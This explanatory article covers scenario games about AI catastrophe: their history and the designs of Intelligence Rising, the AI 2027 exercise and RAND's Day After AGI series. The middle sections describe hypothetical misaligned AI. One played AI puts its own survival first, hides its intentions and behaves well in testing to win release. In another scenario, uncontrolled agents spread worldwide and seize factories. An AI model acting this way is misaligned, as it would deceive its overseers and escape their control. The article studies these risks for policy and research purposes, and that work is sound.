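# Scenario games and serious games about catastrophic AI futures

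## What scenario games are and why people use them for catastrophes

A scenario game is an exercise in which people take roles and make decisions in a hypothetical situation as it unfolds. One person may play a president and another the head of a company, while the facilitator running the game tells them the results of their decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces the military form to Prussia in the late eighteenth century and lists later uses in business, medicine, politics and education. Since 2018, researchers have also used scenario games to think about futures in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe or a political crisis.

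Such a catastrophe can take several forms. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. A race between states or companies to build the most powerful AI may end in war, for example if the side falling behind attacks before the leader can use its system. People may use AI to carry out an attack, such as one on a power grid or one with a biological weapon. A society may also collapse because mass unemployment and disinformation weaken the institutions that hold it together. One story can contain more than one of these.

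Nothing on this scale has happened, so researchers have no past cases to extrapolate from, and nobody can stage a catastrophe as an experiment. Olaf Helmer gave the same reason for gaming nuclear war in the 1950s, when he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force. He said in a speech that a real experiment would have meant dropping bombs on armies and factories, so researchers had to build a model situation instead (quoted in Emery 2021, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's games).

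Avin and colleagues collect five conditions under which role-play suits a problem: the outcome depends on how several actors respond to one another, their options are unclear, many complex organizations may need to work together, large changes are likely, and the decision makers are in conflict. A race to build advanced AI seems to meet all five. But the conditions mostly explain why other methods work poorly on such problems, and games may work poorly on them too.

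### One crisis, several ways of thinking about it

Suppose an AI company finds that its most capable system has copied itself onto computers outside the company's control. The engineers do not know how many copies are running. The company's government wants the system off. A rival government has heard rumors and suspects the story is cover for a weapons program.

An author could turn this into a written scenario, which the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" leading plausibly to some situation. The author decides what every character does. A forecast would give the probability of the crisis, such as a 4 percent chance of an escape of this kind before 2031, which people could later score against what happened. A computer simulation would use equations for how fast the copies spread and how fast defenders find them,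 and an analyst might run it ten thousand times with different settings. The analyst makes judgments when setting up the simulation, and nobody makes decisions while it runs.

In a scenario game, people play the characters in a story. For example, someone playing a chief executive has twenty minutes to decide whether to tell the president, and the other players then respond to whatever that player does, even if the designer never thought of it.

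A tabletop exercise consists mainly of discussion and usually lasts hours. The company's managers could spend an afternoon discussing how to respond as the facilitator fed them news. A wargame is a scenario game with opposing sides whose decisions affect one another. The company, its government and the rival government could be separate teams, each acting on partial information. A wargame need not be about war, and this one could end in a treaty. "Serious game" is a broader term for any game made for a purpose other than entertainment, such as teaching, training or research. A card game that taught students about escaped AI systems in half an hour would qualify, even with no facilitator and no roles.

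Practitioners do not strictly separate these terms. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) call their game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise and also discuss its limitations as a wargame. Both labels fit, since rival teams representing states and companies play it around a table.

### The parts of a game

Most scenario games have the same components, and designers in the 1950s settled many of the choices those components involve.

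The designer starts by defining the roles. In the escape crisis, a player needs to know what the chief executive wants, what she knows and what she has the power to do. RAND's rules, which Emery reprints, limited players who represented a government to moves that its executive could really have made within legal limits. The designer also has to say whether players should do what the real person would probably do or what they think best. RAND held most of its teams to the first instruction but let the American team follow the second, so that it could try strategies that no administration had adopted.

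The starting scenario describes the state of the world when play begins. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture on the games he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bloomfield (1959) describes opening with a series of invented press releases that begin two days before the crisis. He preferred to keep the problem secret until the game opened. Once the players knew it, he had each team write down its goals and how it expected events to go, so that these could be compared with what the team later did.

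Play then proceeds in rounds. An hour at the table can represent a week or a month, and the AI games of Avin and colleagues typically ran for four to eight turns of a year or two each. Between rounds the facilitator describes what has changed, including changes the players didn't cause. In RAND's games, a separate group of players called "Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a technical advance or the death of an important person. In the escape crisis, Nature might black out a data center or leak the story to a newspaper.

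Adjudication means deciding the result of a player's action. Suppose the company asks network operators to cut off the machines running the copies. A rule might remove half of them every time. A roll of the dice might settle whether the request works at all. Or the facilitator might decide that operators at home complied while those abroad refused. RAND's mathematicians chose fixed rules. In their game, the target of a hydrogen-bomb attack lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent each of its population and military forces, provided that the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. RAND's social scientists relied on referees, who ruled on whether each written move was feasible. The referees could also return to an earlier move and play a different sequence from there.

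Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, report the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, and they note that games with rigid rules usually leave no room to explore an alternative that the designer left out. The difficulty is worse for AI than for most subjects because nobody knows how an escaped system would behave, so players' conclusions about its behavior come largely from the adjudicator. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in their early games "depended heavily" on the facilitator's model of the world. Fixed rules do not remove the problem, as RAND's social scientists argued against the mathematicians, who in their view had only hidden the judgment in the choice of variables.

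The last stage is the debrief, in which participants leave their roles and discuss what happened. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and players can dispute rulings they found implausible. According to Bloomfield, practically everyone who had taken part in the political games thought the debrief was perhaps the most valuable part. He advised against holding it straight after play, because the feelings players have in their roles take time to fade.

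### From RAND to the first AI games

Political games predate RAND's. German officers in the 1930s gamed a conflict with Poland in which they had to avoid provoking France, and in the summer of 1941 Japan's Institute for Total War Research played through the coming attack on the United States. The AI games, however, descend mostly from two rival projects at RAND, both called "Cold War Game".

In the mathematicians' version, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies over about two weeks. Its designers hoped it would eventually be used to test real strategies. The social scientists, led by Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, thought it absurdly unrealistic and built their own. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took a few days each and were mainly for working out the design. In the last, thirteen team members,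 including three senior State Department diplomats, worked almost full time for a month. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) discusses three uses for such a game: education, testing strategies before they are used in reality, and finding problems that need research. In 1954, Goldhamer had claimed less for the game, describing it as an intellectual exercise that was not meant as an efficient way to test strategies.

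One round of the mathematicians' game opened with an exchange of hydrogen bombs and another ended in atomic war, while the social scientists' game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that its players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in print turned cautious once they had to choose. Emery argues that realism made the difference, because it engaged the players' emotions and through them their moral intuitions. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the games also differed in their players, rules and aims, and there were only a few rounds of each. Emery acknowledges that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use the bomb.

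Herman Kahn, a physicist who advised the players in the social scientists' last round, became the best-known defender of thinking about nuclear war in detail. In *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) answers critics of a book he had published two years earlier, many of whom thought it immoral to write about fighting such a war at all. He compares them with Victorians who would not discuss forced prostitution and so helped it to continue. He grants that people are often right to avoid a dreadful subject if thinking about it will not improve matters, and that few could live well while dwelling on their own death. But he argues that "when our reluctance to consider danger brings danger nearer, repression has gone too far."

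Kahn's answer to dread was to be detached. Nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's children during an operation, he writes, and an analyst of nuclear war should likewise be free to use plain professional language. He admits that the work takes either an iron will or an unpleasant degree of detachment. His argument supports studying catastrophes but gives no particular reason to do so through games. It also fits poorly with the experience of the social scientists' players, who seem to have learned restraint because they could not stay detached.

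The phrase "serious games" came into use through Clark Abt, an American researcher who had designed TEMPER, a computer game that military officers used to study the Cold War on a world scale. Wilkinson, in *A Brief History of Serious Games*, dates Abt's coinage to 1970 and notes that discussion of the practical uses of play goes back to Plato. Abt required a serious game to have an "explicit and carefully thought-out educational purpose" (quoted in the Serious Games Society's *Origins of the Serious Game Name*, 2016), but said it could also entertain. The term now also covers games for research.

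In business, the argument for play came from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners were well known for their written scenarios. The planners worried that these scenarios would be "like water on a stone" (quoted in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*) unless they changed decision makers' mental picture of reality. Arie de Geus, who coordinated planning for the group, made the case for play in his 1988 article "Planning as Learning". Its most famous line, quoted in Arthur D. Little's *The Challenges of Profound Change*, is that a company's only lasting advantage will be "its managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors."

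Play was one way to speed up that learning. In Shell's strategy reviews, a team of managers drew a joint map of its business, turned the map into a computer model and then played with the model to see how things might develop. The reviews were popular, and Shell carried out many difficult decisions afterwards. But de Geus reports in *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, on his website, that two years later most of the teams showed no sign of a better way of making decisions. This admission from the method's best-known advocate deserves some weight, although he gives no figures.

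AI strategy researchers took up scenario games late. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier use of role-play in the study of AI futures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date their first games to 2018. Those games were free-form, and players chose their roles and did whatever they could think of. A five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the late summer of 2019 produced the first complete structured version. By early 2020 the team had run more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants.

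### What people claim for the games

People who recommend scenario games for catastrophes tend to treat three separate claims as one: that games make a frightening future bearable to consider, that they teach, and that they provide evidence about what will happen. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a game might make the future easier to think about but give players a mistaken picture of AI, or it might upset them but improve their understanding.

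If Kahn is right that dread keeps people from looking at a danger they could reduce, anything that lowers the dread is useful. The early games give little reason to think that play lowers it. Davison's players felt crushed, and in a survey Emery cites, 64.9 percent of 77 participants in MIT's political-military games reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. That involvement may not have been distress, since people can also be deeply absorbed in something they enjoy. A proper test would present the same future to some people as a game and to others as a briefing or a text, then measure their state anxiety (how anxious they feel at that moment) and whether they are willing to keep thinking about the subject.

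Bloomfield reports wide agreement that the clearest successes of political games were educational. He bases this largely on the enthusiasm of players and instructors, which is weak evidence of learning. He also describes a strongly anti-American student who played the US Secretary of State and came away with grudging admiration for the real one. The student may have understood the job better, or he may have come to sympathize with a character he had spent days defending. Telling these apart would require at least a comparison with students who studied the same crisis in another way.

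The claim about the future is the boldest, and Bloomfield called it "the ultimate temerity". He argued that any simulation distorts reality and that Americans playing Soviet leaders may not react as Soviet leaders would. The difference between player and role is even greater when a person plays an AI system. Bloomfield still cited some striking successes. In 1958, for example, MIT students anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, while the umpires doubted that it was plausible. But he did not count the failures, so the successes do not show how often a game is right. Finding out would require scoring forecasts that players wrote down in advance and comparing them with forecasts from people who never played. A weaker version of the claim requires only that a game bring up a possibility planners had overlooked, which it can do without indicating how likely that possibility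 is.

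## How a game about an AI catastrophe is played

Designers of games about advanced AI must decide how fast AI improves during play, which people and organizations have a role, and whether the AI itself is a player. Three designs differ widely in these choices: Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise based on its forecast AI 2027, and RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

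### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, which Avin conceived at CSER in Cambridge, is about a race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, a session usually has 4 to 12 players and takes about four hours. There are five versions, including a free-form one for large groups and an educational board game. The rules below are mainly those of the structured role-play game.

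Players form four teams, two states and two companies. The game's player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the companies could be OpenAI or DeepSeek, and that a large group could add another. In an early eight-player version, each government had a head of state and a defense chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab.

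Each team has scores for hard power (its military), soft power (its ability to shape opinion and attract people), cyber power (its ability to hack others and defend itself) and budget. It also has a stock of "AI talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power combined. All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams bargain, and then each commits to its decisions without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything its players can describe, such as a treaty, a bribe or a naval blockade. Under the rules in the slides, at least one must be public. The facilitator resolves secret actions in private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the limit of two actions creates an "attention economy", in which a government that uses both on a trade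 dispute has none left for AI safety. In the earlier free-form games, Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance of doing.

The team also has to assign all of its AI talent to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The tree has four levels and two branches, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. A discovery brings rewards and opens up applications. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds a unit of talent, a product built on it adds a point of budget, and a capability called "automated propaganda" adds a point of soft power. Some applications also create "concerns", harms that reduce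 global stability unless players address them.

The two kinds of transformative system at the top of the tree are AGI, which in this game means a single agent pursuing goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of narrower systems that can together do the same work. A team wins by developing either one safely. It can also win by getting one of its four scores 3 points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn, which gives the other teams one chance to respond. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if anyone develops a transformative system without enough safety measures.

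The slides list no outcome in which all four teams win, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. This could strongly affect how people play, because a player who has been told how to win may have a stronger or weaker reason to race than the real official they represent. In *AGI development role-playing game*, a variant by someone who had played Intelligence Rising, each group has its own goals, resources and weaknesses, and declaring a winner is optional.

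In the game, the United States holds an election every two turns. The facilitator decides the result with a dice roll, after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. If the teams sign a treaty to slow AI development, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it is complying. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification.

### One turn with invented numbers

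The numbers and events in this example are invented, but most of the procedure follows the published rules. Each die succeeds on a 5 or a 6, as in the slides. Research gets one die per unit of talent, as Avin and colleagues describe, and a point of power is assumed to give one die as well.

Suppose it is the fourth turn and global stability has fallen to 4. China has 6 points of cyber power and the American company has 3. The company has five units of AI talent and needs to finish one more research project before it can build AGI. It puts four units into that project and one into safety research. China secretly orders its hackers to copy the company's work. The United States publicly proposes a law requiring companies to get a license to train large AI systems.

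The facilitator starts with the research project. Suppose the rules require two successes for a discovery at this level. The chance that all four dice fail is (2/3)⁴, or 16/81. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 4 × (1/3) × (2/3)³, or 32/81. That leaves 33/81, about 41 percent, for two or more successes. The company rolls 6, 5, 2 and 1, so it completes the project. A fifth die would have raised its chance to 54 percent, so under these rules the players' choice to spend one unit of talent on safety lowered that chance by 13 percentage points. The safety die then comes up 3, and the company gets nothing for it.

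Next, China tries to steal the company's research. China will roll six dice and the company three, and the theft works if China has more successes, which has about a 63 percent chance of happening. Before anyone rolls, the company's player points out that she disconnected her research computers from the internet two turns ago. No rule covers this, but the facilitator thinks it should count for something and gives her two more dice, which cuts China's chance to about 46 percent. Another facilitator might have replied that spies can carry a disk out of a building, and left the odds unchanged. China rolls three successes against two and gets the research.

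The licensing law depends even more on the facilitator. The United States rolls five dice for its soft power and gets one success, but no rule determines what law one success produces. The facilitator announces that Congress has passed a law that exempts every system already in development. Finally, a product from the previous turn has put many office workers out of a job, and no team has dealt with it, so under the rules global stability drops by one point to 3.

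On the next turn, both the American company and China can deploy a transformative system. Suppose the facilitator gives each system a 60 percent chance of being safe, based on the safety research completed so far. In Intelligence Rising, each deploying team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If both teams deploy, the theft has therefore reduced everyone's chance of a good ending from 60 percent to 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6).

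This apparent lesson about espionage depends on treating the two rolls as independent. China copied the company's research, so its system may well have the same flaws and safeguards. If the two systems were always safe or unsafe together, the chance would still be 60 percent. The initial 60 percent is also a judgment, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe.

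### The AI 2027 exercise

AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their own successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The written version has two endings, one of them disastrous, and the exercise lets people look for other endings.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session he took part in. About a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the US President and another the President's chief of staff. A single player represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. In each 30-minute round, which covered a few months in the game, the players pursued their characters' goals, drawing on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security. The AI's abilities grew at the rate given in the forecast, and the players could not change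 it.

Before acting, Adler rolled dice to find out what his character, an AI, valued. He got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. A different roll could have given him an AI that shared human values.

In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes at the end, so players find out whether a system is safe only after they have made nearly all their decisions. Because the roll in the AI 2027 exercise comes at the start, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its developers) can act on its goals from the first round. It can make promises, hide its intentions and help train its successors while the other players are still deciding how far to trust it.

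### RAND's crisis meetings, and a game between states

In RAND's series, the players are all on the same side and there is no race to win. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise for 10 to 16 people. In the four runs it reports, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but need not imitate anyone who has held the job.

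The exercise has two turns. In turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on an unfolding crisis and answers questions. The members discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs, and agree on advice for the President. In turn 2, they receive another briefing, usually with worse news, and advise again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their original advice. In some sessions, they also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

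The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learns that the attack was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls and whose motives are unknown. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

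The RAND team writes both turns in advance, so the committee's recommendations in turn 1 cannot change the attacker it meets in turn 2, and there are no opposing moves to adjudicate. This would be a serious defect in a wargame, but the exercise has a narrower purpose. Smith and colleagues think the US government will probably respond to particular AGI crises rather than rely mainly on policies made in advance. They therefore want to know which questions officials try to answer first, which capabilities they wish they had and which plans they wish someone had written. A notetaker records these, and the team compares the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

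Players need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials and repeat the exercise with different groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) uses the format for another crisis. Intelligence Rising takes much more of its players' time. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had tried hard to make a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work", although an abridged game of about three hours exists.

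RAND also has a game about relations between states, called Tsunami. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to study how national leaders make decisions while they develop AGI and bring it into their societies, under economic, military and cultural pressure. Tsunami is closer in subject to Intelligence Rising than to the Day After AGI exercises. It focuses on how AGI affects relationships between countries, whereas the committee in Robot Insurgency is trying to get its own country through an immediate crisis.

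### What the designers decide in advance

The three main designs leave different things open.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | Day After AGI (Robot Insurgency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Fast by design; exact timing depends on talent and dice | Fixed by the forecast | Fixed; the crisis comes 12 to 18 months from now |
| Who can act | Two states and two or more companies | About a dozen characters, including the AI | US officials on one committee |
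| Whether the AI is dangerous | Decided at the end, usually by dice | Decided by dice at the start | Written into the scenario |
| What players control | Policy, research priorities, treaties, attacks | Their characters' choices, including the AI's | Their advice to the President |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they made AI progress in Intelligence Rising faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking AI might advance faster than they had expected. Avin and colleagues give three more reasons: it is hard to role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, a quick pace is more dramatic, and decision makers would most need to prepare if transformative AI came within decades. They tell players about this assumption in every debrief. These seem like reasonable grounds for a design choice. But CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among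 the game's purposes, and a player who leaves more convinced that AI will advance quickly is responding to a pace the designers chose, and the game is not independent evidence for that pace.

RAND's designers made nearly the opposite choice and had players assume that technology and world politics are much as they are today, except for what the scenario changes. This lets officials use what they know about existing agencies and weaknesses, but it leaves out the years of economic and political change that might come before such a crisis.

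The choice of actors matters too. Intelligence Rising has no team for the European Union, the courts or the public, though the facilitator can bring any of them into the story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend this partly from experience. They tried other teams in early games, and those that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over it had few options and rarely affected the outcome much. This is some evidence for leaving them out, but the facilitators also decided what those teams' actions achieved, so the result may partly reflect their own view of who matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a larger wargame with many more actors would probably be worthwhile. RAND's committee is narrower still. Its members can discuss China as a suspect or a possible partner, but no player represents China.

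Some assumptions are harder to notice because they look like events in the story. Intelligence Rising is designed so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. A government team that falls behind has met a difficulty built into the game, so the fact that governments struggle is not much of a finding by itself. The players could still have chosen differently, however, and comparing the choices of different groups may be informative.

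The chance that the AI is misaligned is probably the most contested assumption. Adler reports that he and the AI 2027 team believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, which is why the exercise uses dice to decide the AI's values. Someone still has to choose the odds, and if five of the six faces on a die stood for dangerous values, players would see many more catastrophes than if one did, however wisely they acted. In Intelligence Rising, players can influence the odds by investing in safety research, but the facilitator decides how much that research helps. In Robot Insurgency, the chance is 100 percent because the scenario is meant to test how officials would respond once control is lost.

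### How a person can play something cleverer than any person

An American playing a Soviet leader in a 1950s game could at least read what Soviet leaders had said and done. Someone playing an AI system far more capable than people has no such record to read, and would have to be as clever as the system to work out its best plan.

While playing, Adler thought that all his plans were probably worse than what a real superintelligence would come up with. The AI 2027 exercise partly avoids this problem by limiting what the player has to decide. The forecast determines how capable the AI is in each round, the dice determine what it wants, and the player decides how it uses its abilities to get it. An AI that can train its own successor can do so in the game even if the player has no idea how, but its strategy is still one that a person thought of in half an hour.

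Having a person play an AI that is supposed to be cleverer than they are might make the game's warnings more credible, because it would tend to understate the danger. If an ordinary person with the AI's assigned abilities can outmaneuver the other players, a cleverer system with the same abilities should be able to do at least as well, and it might succeed even where the person fails.

The argument holds only if the facilitator doesn't overrate the AI's plans. If the AI's player says she will persuade a general to hand over access to a weapons network, a facilitator who believes that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything will let the plan succeed. A game can therefore make the AI look either more or less dangerous than it would be.

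In Intelligence Rising, no team plays the AI and the story generally ends when a transformative system arrives, so the players mostly don't have to imagine what the system would do next. But this leaves the AI as an object for the teams to build, steal or attack. No player can make it behave well during testing in order to be released, or have it offer an alliance to the side that is losing the race.

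RAND's solution is to script the effects of the AI's actions and leave out the reasoning behind them. Robot Insurgency includes agents that spread and seize factories, but its designers didn't need to work out how or why the agents do this. Officials in a real crisis might know equally little. But a scripted AI cannot react to what the players do. If the committee recommends shutting down computer networks to stop the agents from spreading, it never finds out whether the agents had prepared for that, and a plan that seems adequate against the script could fail against an opponent that adapts.

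A designer could give the AI's side some of the speed and information that a real system might have by assigning the role to several people, allowing them extra time or showing them the other teams' secret actions. The AI's side would still be limited to plans that someone in the room could think of.

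## What has happened in the AI games played so far

The most detailed account of how people play games about advanced AI is Gruetzemacher and colleagues' review of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for a total of almost 200 hours. RAND has since published results from dozens of its crisis meetings, and some players of the AI 2027 exercise or a variant of it have written about single sessions.

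### Who played Intelligence Rising, and who kept the record

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members, usually with 8 to 12 players. Of these 38 games, 14 were for think tanks, charities and university courses, six for student groups and four for AI companies. Nearly half of all the games took place in the UK.

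In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. This probably made their moves more realistic than a random group's. But the team found its players by word of mouth, largely among people already interested in AI risk, so the results may not apply to the officials they played.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill out a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, by how prominent they had been. Facilitators filled out the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. When the study began, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator separately listed what policymakers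 should know, which storylines kept recurring and how their own views had changed. The three then grouped their answers together.

The findings therefore rest heavily on memory, in some cases of games played almost four years earlier. The same three people helped design the game, decided what players' actions achieved and co-wrote the paper, and they exchanged experiences throughout. They acknowledge all of this. They usually describe frequency with phrases like "often" and "in quite a few games", and seldom give counts.

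A record of this kind is good evidence that an outcome occurred in a game, and so that a group of fairly knowledgeable people can reach it. It is weaker evidence of how often games produce that outcome. It can't show how often the real world would, because the players knew they were playing and the designers chose the rules. Since no group played under deliberately different rules for comparison, it is often hard to tell whether a result came from the players or the game.

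### Theft, blocs and falling stability

The theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in the 43 games. Early on, governments and sometimes companies spied on their rivals' research. By the late game, the bloc that was behind in AI was often ahead in cyber power and would steal the other bloc's work. These thefts sometimes succeeded even when the target government and its companies had pooled their defenses. Players who had led for hours could find in the last turn that their lead was gone because they had neglected security.

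Theft of an AI system seems like a realistic danger, but it is also one of the few ways the game's rules let a trailing team catch up at once. Real thieves might need months to get a stolen system working.

The teams also tended to divide along national lines. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their moves together, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. The US government team often spent the early turns trying to win over US companies, which went behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did behind their government's. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising to stop advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

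Later in the game, China often nationalized its company, while American attempts at nationalization were less common and often ended in a partnership that left the company in charge of deployment. The facilitators contributed to this difference. When the US team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitators could require it to pass extra checks that stood for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. These checks may represent American politics fairly, but the finding that nationalization is harder in the United States partly reflects what the facilitators already believed.

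No rule made the Chinese teams sit together, so that result reflects the players' choices. But most players were American or European, and they were acting out their own idea of how a Chinese company relates to its government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were less comfortable portraying Chinese actors than Western ones, and they doubt that more confident portrayals are more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

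Players representing the Chinese government tended to make safe AI a priority, so when China won, the teams had often reduced the risks as far as they could. In one of the paper's more surprising conclusions, the facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They seem to have given some weight to how Western players imagine the Chinese government, which is weak evidence of how careful it would be, though there may be good arguments for their view.

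Global stability usually fell. In the paper's example, it drops from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI and hostile acts between the United States and China. The game's design makes a fall unsurprising, so how the government players spent their two actions per turn is more informative. They mostly responded to problems that had already appeared, and some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to automating large parts of the economy. The US team was also often preoccupied with elections and sometimes used its actions only to help its party win the next one.

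Conflict was common toward the end of the games. In around a third of the most recent games, China used force to take Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development in the West but didn't stop it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from finishing its system, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that running the games has significantly increased their own fear of a war over AI. They were reacting partly to outcomes they had adjudicated, so their increased fear shouldn't count as separate evidence.

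### Teams paused early but never at the end

No team in any of the games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the risks, and players in company roles had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. At least one team championed AI safety in almost every game. Yet companies close to transformative AI tended to ignore safety research until the last moment, then rush to complete what was missing or try to get governments to pay for it.

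Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams often prevented a catastrophe by pausing before they reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, which gave them time to check that the technology was safe. They add that such caution may be less realistic.

The two results are consistent if waiting is riskier near the end. A team that is one turn from transformative AI may have a rival that is equally close, and several teams often finished on the same turn. If the team waits alone, the rival can deploy first. An earlier pause can include the rivals, but in the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

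But players also had reasons to deploy that real decision makers would lack. Deploying a safe system wins the game, the session is nearly over, people want to see how the story ends, and nobody in the room will die after a bad dice roll. A real chief executive, though, would face pressure from investors and staff that players don't feel. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. Organizers could test the effect of the game's incentives by removing the victory conditions from half of the games, or by telling players that the story will continue for several turns after the first system arrives, and seeing whether teams still refuse to wait.

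The benefit of early pauses is also uncertain. Groups that agreed to pause may have contained more cooperative players, who might have done well anyway. The facilitators, who all think safety research is vital, judged how much safer the extra time had made the final system.

The designers built the game around a race, so it can illustrate how a race might go wrong, but it adds little evidence that the real one will. Axios went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition in AI.

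### RAND's crisis meetings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own games about AI futures so that everyone can compare lessons. RAND's series allows some comparison, since it has different designers, players and rules. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. The published reports cover far fewer.

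RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers one of the larger sets, 26 games about economic and social disruption that were played from April 2025 to May 2026. The players included former government officials, leaders from business and civil society, AI policy experts and think tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job much faster than retraining programs or unemployment systems could respond. They also saw that if output grew while employment fell, the government would collect less income tax just as more people needed its help. Players worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest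 at home and adopting it more slowly could reduce the United States' economic and political influence abroad.

RAND recommends that the government monitor the labor market in real time and authorize in advance emergency spending that would begin once job losses pass a set threshold. It also wants the government to evaluate advanced AI systems itself, without relying on the companies' reports, and to have a plan for dealing with dominant AI companies. RAND further suggests testing shorter working weeks, universal basic income and national service before a crisis, and coordinating with other countries on how to tax AI.

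Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard template. RAND then used an internal AI tool to synthesize the notes, and its researchers reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. The tool makes it practical to combine 26 sessions, and the notes are a better record than memories of games played years ago. But a synthesis probably favors recurring themes. It could easily omit an odd idea that one player had in one session, even though that idea might be the most useful result of the series.

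RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and about jobs lost to AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

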